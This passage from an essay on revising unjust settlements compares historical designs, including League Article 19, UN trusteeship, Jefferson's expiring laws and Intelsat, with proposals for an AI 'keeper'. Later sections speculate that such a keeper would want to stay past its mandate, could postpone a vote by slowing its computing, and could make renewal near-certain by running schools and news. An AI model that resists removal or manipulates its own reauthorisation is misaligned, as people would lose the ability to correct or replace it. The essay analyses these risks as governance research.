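Carr thought Article 19 rested on the illusion that states would give up what they held because an assembly advised them to. His own alternative favours the states best able to threaten, which are not necessarily those with the best claims. The main policy recommendation of *The Twenty Years' Crisis* was appeasement. Wilson (2009) points out in *E.H. Carr's The Twenty Years' Crisis* that Britain had abandoned that policy towards Germany well before the book appeared in September 1939. The revisions of the 1930s suggest that Carr was right that governments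 respond to threats, but too hopeful about the results.

Carr also considered an enforcer that nobody could threaten. The Soviet Union, Italy and Germany had banned strikes and were ruthless enough to make the ban work. In theory, he wrote, a powerful and authoritarian superstate could remove force from international disputes in the same way. He set the idea aside as impractical, but a keeper would be a superstate of this kind. It would remove the threats that Carr thought peaceful change required, and a procedure like Article 19 would then be backed by even less pressure.

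But a keeper could leave room for other kinds of pressure. It might ban armies and still protect strikes and boycotts. If the larger people in the river valley supplied the port's dockworkers, they could stop the cranes until the smaller people agreed to talk. This would work only as long as the port needed them, because a strike would put no pressure on the smaller people once machines unloaded the ships.

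### Trusteeship

After 1945 the United Nations put eleven territories under trusteeship. Ten were former German colonies that the League of Nations had already assigned to other countries, and the eleventh was Italian Somaliland. The countries that ran the territories agreed to lead them towards self-government or independence, so they accepted from the start that the arrangement would end. Only Somaliland had a fixed date, ten years ahead, and it became independent on time in 1960.

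A Trusteeship Council examined yearly reports, sent missions to the territories and heard petitions from their inhabitants. Julius Nyerere, later Tanganyika's first president, addressed the council in 1955. A UN mission had recently suggested that Tanganyika could govern itself within 20 to 25 years, which Britain thought too soon. Tanganyika became independent in 1961.

The right to petition did not give people power over the outcome. Marshall Islanders asked the UN Trusteeship Council in 1954 to stop American nuclear tests on their islands, and the tests went on until 1958. The countries that ran the territories held half of the Council's seats. South Africa avoided supervision by refusing to place South West Africa, now Namibia, under trusteeship, and ruled it until 1990.

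The last trusteeship ended in 1994, when Palau became independent of the United States in free association with it. The United States had no serious rival that year, so decline does not explain its departure. It also kept responsibility for Palau's defence, so it gave up little by leaving. It is hard to say how much the system hastened independence elsewhere. Tanganyika was a trust territory, and its neighbours Uganda and Kenya, which were ordinary British territories, became independent within about two years of it. Trusteeship did at least give people without a state a place to complain, which Article 19 had not.

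### An election in place of a war

In Modelski's theory of world leadership, a global war does roughly what an election does within a country. Rival coalitions form around different programmes, a contest decides between them, and the winner carries out its programme. Modelski called the contest a "macrodecision" and saw no reason why it had to be violent. He thought democracies could find a substitute for war, though he admitted that nobody had yet invented the procedures.

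Modelski (2005), in *Long-Term Trends in World Politics*, sketched two ways the next contest might go. The democracies might form a bloc that held most of the world's people, wealth and weapons and a majority in the United Nations, so that attacking it would be pointless. Or several powers might form alliances that mixed democracies with other states. He thought the second outcome could keep the world from splitting deeply into two camps but would carry a greater risk of a large war.

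In the scenario with a dominant bloc, the vote keeps the peace because everyone already knows who would win a war. An election achieves more when the losers could fight but choose to obey, usually because they expect another chance to win. A keeper could make the losers obey regardless, but deciding who votes would be difficult. Suppose the larger of the valley's two peoples has 3 million members and the smaller has 1 million. If every person has a vote, the larger people win every time and can take the whole port. If each people has one vote, the result is a tie and the partition stands.

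Modelski's election would also choose a leader for the whole system, who might have no interest in the valley. Most of the settlements disputed after 1815 or 1945 were too minor to determine who led the world, and a new leader often left them in place.

### Terms that expire

In September 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that every constitution and every law should lapse after 19 years. "The earth belongs always to the living generation," he argued, in a passage William MacAskill quotes in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). Jefferson took the number from French mortality tables. He calculated that half of the adults alive on any given day would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, and the survivors would no longer be a majority of those entitled to decide.

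He anticipated the objection that people can always repeal a law they dislike. He replied that repeal is not equivalent to automatic expiry, because factions, bribery and unequal representation get in the way. Supermajority rules illustrate the difference. If repealing the partition takes 67 votes in a council of 100, 34 defenders can preserve it indefinitely, whereas 34 opponents could end it if it lapsed unless 67 members voted to renew it. But the same renewal rule would let 34 members end a settlement that protects a small people from a large one.

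Madison replied in February 1790. He feared that a government which kept expiring would lose the respect that comes with age, and that each deadline would stir up factions. If property rights lapsed with the laws behind them, people who wanted the old rights back would fight those who wanted new ones, and property would lose value as the date approached. He also argued that the dead leave improvements as well as burdens, so the living owe something in return. He thought it was enough to treat people as consenting to a law as long as they left it in force.

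Madison's argument from silent consent is weak for people who have no means of objecting, and so is Jefferson's scheme. If the American Constitution had expired in 1808, the roughly one-sixth of the population who were enslaved would have had no vote on its replacement.

Intelsat, the international body that built the first global satellite communications network, is MacAskill's example of an expiring agreement that worked. Its founders signed interim agreements in 1964 that gave the American member, Comsat, more than half of the votes. Other countries were more willing to join because these terms were temporary. Negotiations over permanent agreements began five years later, and the agreements that came into force in 1973 capped any member's share of the votes at 40 percent.

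The United States accepted this loss of control during the years of the Moon landings, when it was far ahead in space. But it had reason to compromise, because a telephone call by satellite needs a ground station at both ends, so the system depended on other countries' cooperation. A keeper might need nothing from the communities it governed, and in that case a date for renegotiation would give them little leverage.

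An agreement with an expiry date can also become permanent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed five countries to keep nuclear weapons while its other members renounced them. It came into force in 1970 for an initial 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. The countries without nuclear weapons obtained some promises in return, including work on a nuclear test ban, but they could no longer bargain over renewal.

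MacAskill proposes adding a reauthorisation clause to major new laws and institutions, so that they expire after, say, 20 years unless people approve them again. He thinks this is most useful for questions nobody yet knows how to answer, such as what rights AI systems should have, who may use the resources of space, and how to govern a project to build AGI, all of which a keeper would raise.

He adds that the period could depend on computation instead of the calendar, since AI might bring a great deal of change in a few years. Suppose a keeper's approval expires after 20 units of computation, and it uses 1 unit in its first year and twice as many each year after that. The first term lasts a little over four years, the next about one year, and the third less than eight months. Human voters would soon have no time to judge one term before the next began. A keeper could also postpone a vote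 by slowing its own computing, so a fixed date, though cruder, is harder to manipulate.

### Designs for a keeper

In 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked whether humanity should build a global "AI Nanny" to delay more powerful AI until people understood it better. The Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than people, have access to worldwide surveillance, and control a large force of robots. Goertzel wrote that it should strongly resist changing its goals or rapidly raising its intelligence, and should avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of them beforehand. It should also listen to thoughtful people who suspected it of misreading its goals. Within 200 years, it should hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI.

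This mandate is limited in time more than in scope, because the Nanny would also help to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and would suppress any technology that threatened its work. The mandate's limits would do little for a small group with a just complaint, since a strong majority of Greeks, for example, might never have objected to helotage. The majority rule also applies to what the Nanny does, not to what it leaves in place, so an existing partition might never be judged. The Nanny would eventually hand over to another machine, with no promise that people could approve the successor.

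A keeper could instead let only approved sources, such as voting, change its values, as *AGI and Lock-in* suggests. It could then guard the valley's line against armies, hackers and drift in its own values, and still move the line the day after a valid vote.

The voting rules would then matter most, and they would have to be as stable as the keeper. Rules written for human voters might fail if a community could create a million digital citizens overnight. If the keeper refused to count their votes, it might be excluding people with real interests. Allowing voters to change the voting rules would solve this, but it would also let a majority disenfranchise everyone else.

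The table compares all these designs by who can start a revision, who judges it, whether the people wronged can take part, and what happens at the handover.

| Design | Who can start a revision | Who judges it | Can the wronged take part? | Handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 19 | A League member | The Assembly, then the treaty's signatories | Only if they have a state | None, so the old terms stay |
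| UN trusteeship | The UN or the administering country | The same two | By petition, and sometimes by referendum | To a local government |
| Modelski's election | Rival coalitions of states | The voters, still undefined | Through a state or an ally | To a new world leader |
| Jefferson's 19 years | Nobody needs to | A majority of voters | Only if they can vote | The law lapses unless renewed |
| Intelsat | Nobody needs to | Member governments | If their government is a member | Interim terms last until new ones begin |
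| Reauthorised keeper | Nobody needs to | Whoever the clause names | If the clause includes them | Undecided if approval fails |
| AI Nanny | Anyone may suggest that it has erred | The Nanny | By suggestion, or as part of a strong majority | To a more intelligent AI |
| Keeper bound by votes | Whoever its rules name | Voters | If they can vote | None, because only the terms change |

Automatic expiry best solves the problem of starting a revision, because nobody has to persuade the beneficiaries to reconsider the settlement. None of the designs guarantees the wronged a say. Trusteeship comes closest, because people could petition without a government's permission. A keeper could improve on it by letting any sufficiently large group demand a review of the settlement it lives under, and by having judges whom neither side controls decide the outcome. But Carr's doubt about tribunals would still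 apply, because the judges would need a standard of fairness that both sides accepted.

By default, the people who built the keeper might answer all four questions. MacAskill says in *How to Make the Future Better* that the governing board of a superintelligence project would probably make the final decision wherever the system's constitution was unclear or somebody wanted to change it. He therefore favours a multilateral project, or a national one with power widely spread within the country. Like Bolivia, communities with no seat on the board could complain but would have no vote.

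### Temporary power that extends itself

A time limit is useful only if the enforcer cannot remove it. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, also from Forethought, MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders are secure for only ten years. They use those years to make themselves secure for another twenty, and those twenty to secure the next forty, a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity".

Suppose each of these terms carries a 5 percent risk that the leaders lose power. Seven terms, doubling from 10 years to 640, cover 1,270 years, and the leaders have about a 70 percent chance of keeping power throughout. If every term lasted ten years and carried the same risk, covering the same period would take 127 terms, and their chance would be about 1 in 700. After the first ten years, it might therefore be too late for anyone to stop them, even though nothing permanent would exist yet.

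Even well-meaning leaders may want to stay in power, since doing so usually helps them protect whatever they value, and they may think it reckless to risk a successor with worse values. *AGI and Lock-in* adds that many costs of stability are fixed. Once a society has paid for central enforcement of its agreements and constant checks on its AI systems, making the arrangement last ten or a hundred times longer may add little expense. A government could build these systems to survive a dangerous decade and still have them afterward.

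A keeper with a 20-year mandate to protect the smaller people's port would have the same motive. If its departure would endanger the port, its goal would give it a reason to stay. Nobody could force it out, so before switching it on, its makers would have to make sure that leaving on time was one of its goals and ranked above protecting the port.

Even a keeper that meant to obey the vote could make renewal nearly certain. It might run the schools and the news, or do its job so well that people forgot how to manage without it. Voters could approve it freely every 20 years and still have less of a real choice each time. Its makers could forbid it to campaign, have somebody else run the vote, and require communities to keep using their own courts and mediators. These precautions would help most in the early terms, while people still remembered life without it.

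### The contest for succession

If the keeper did leave on time, the danger would be a fight over what came next. Everyone would know the date years ahead and could prepare. Suppose that on the day the keeper switches off, whichever side attacks first has an 80 percent chance of winning the port, and that fighting costs each side 0.2 of the port's value. Attacking first is then worth 0.6 to either side. No division of the port can give both sides 0.6, so each has reason to attack first, even if both would rather have peace.

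If the keeper's successor had the same powers, the prize would be worth far more than any port, because a group that controlled the choice of successor might rule for as long as the successor lasted. We also can't count on an outgoing leader to be careful. In *Long-Term Trends in World Politics*, Modelski compares a world power past its peak to a lame duck, an official near the end of a term. He thinks such powers are tempted into imperial adventures, and cites Britain's war against the Boer republics in 1899 and the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. He chose these cases to fit his cycle, so they are weak evidence of a general tendency, but they count against assuming that a time limit makes a ruler careful.

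Intelsat avoided a gap by keeping the interim terms in force until the permanent ones were ready. A keeper could likewise stay on until its successor was running. But then anyone who liked the existing order could prolong it, and the keeper's term, by refusing to agree on a successor, and the keeper might become permanent. A firm end date would avoid that risk but could lead to a war.

The safest way around this dilemma may be to keep the enforcer but let the settlements expire. The enforcer would still ban force, but the terms of each settlement would lapse every 20 years, on staggered dates. With 100 settlements, five would come up for review each year, so they would never all be at stake at once. In the model of correction rates, this would raise the rate of peaceful correction without bringing back the violent changes that follow an enforcer's decline. It would not help if the enforcer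 itself were unjust, and people who feared that most would still want a way to dismiss it.

Much would depend on what happened if the two sides failed to agree. Suppose the larger people hold a tenth of the port when the partition lapses:

- If the old terms continue, the smaller people can refuse every offer and keep nine-tenths.
- If the port closes until they agree, both sides lose by waiting. The richer side can wait longer, and the partition made the smaller people richer.
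- If each side gets half, the larger people need not accept less, and the smaller people have no reason to offer more.

Equal shares would suit the larger people much better than the old terms, but they might still object that they are three times as numerous. Whoever wrote the fallback rule would in effect set the terms of every later bargain, so the communities would need a way to revise that rule too.
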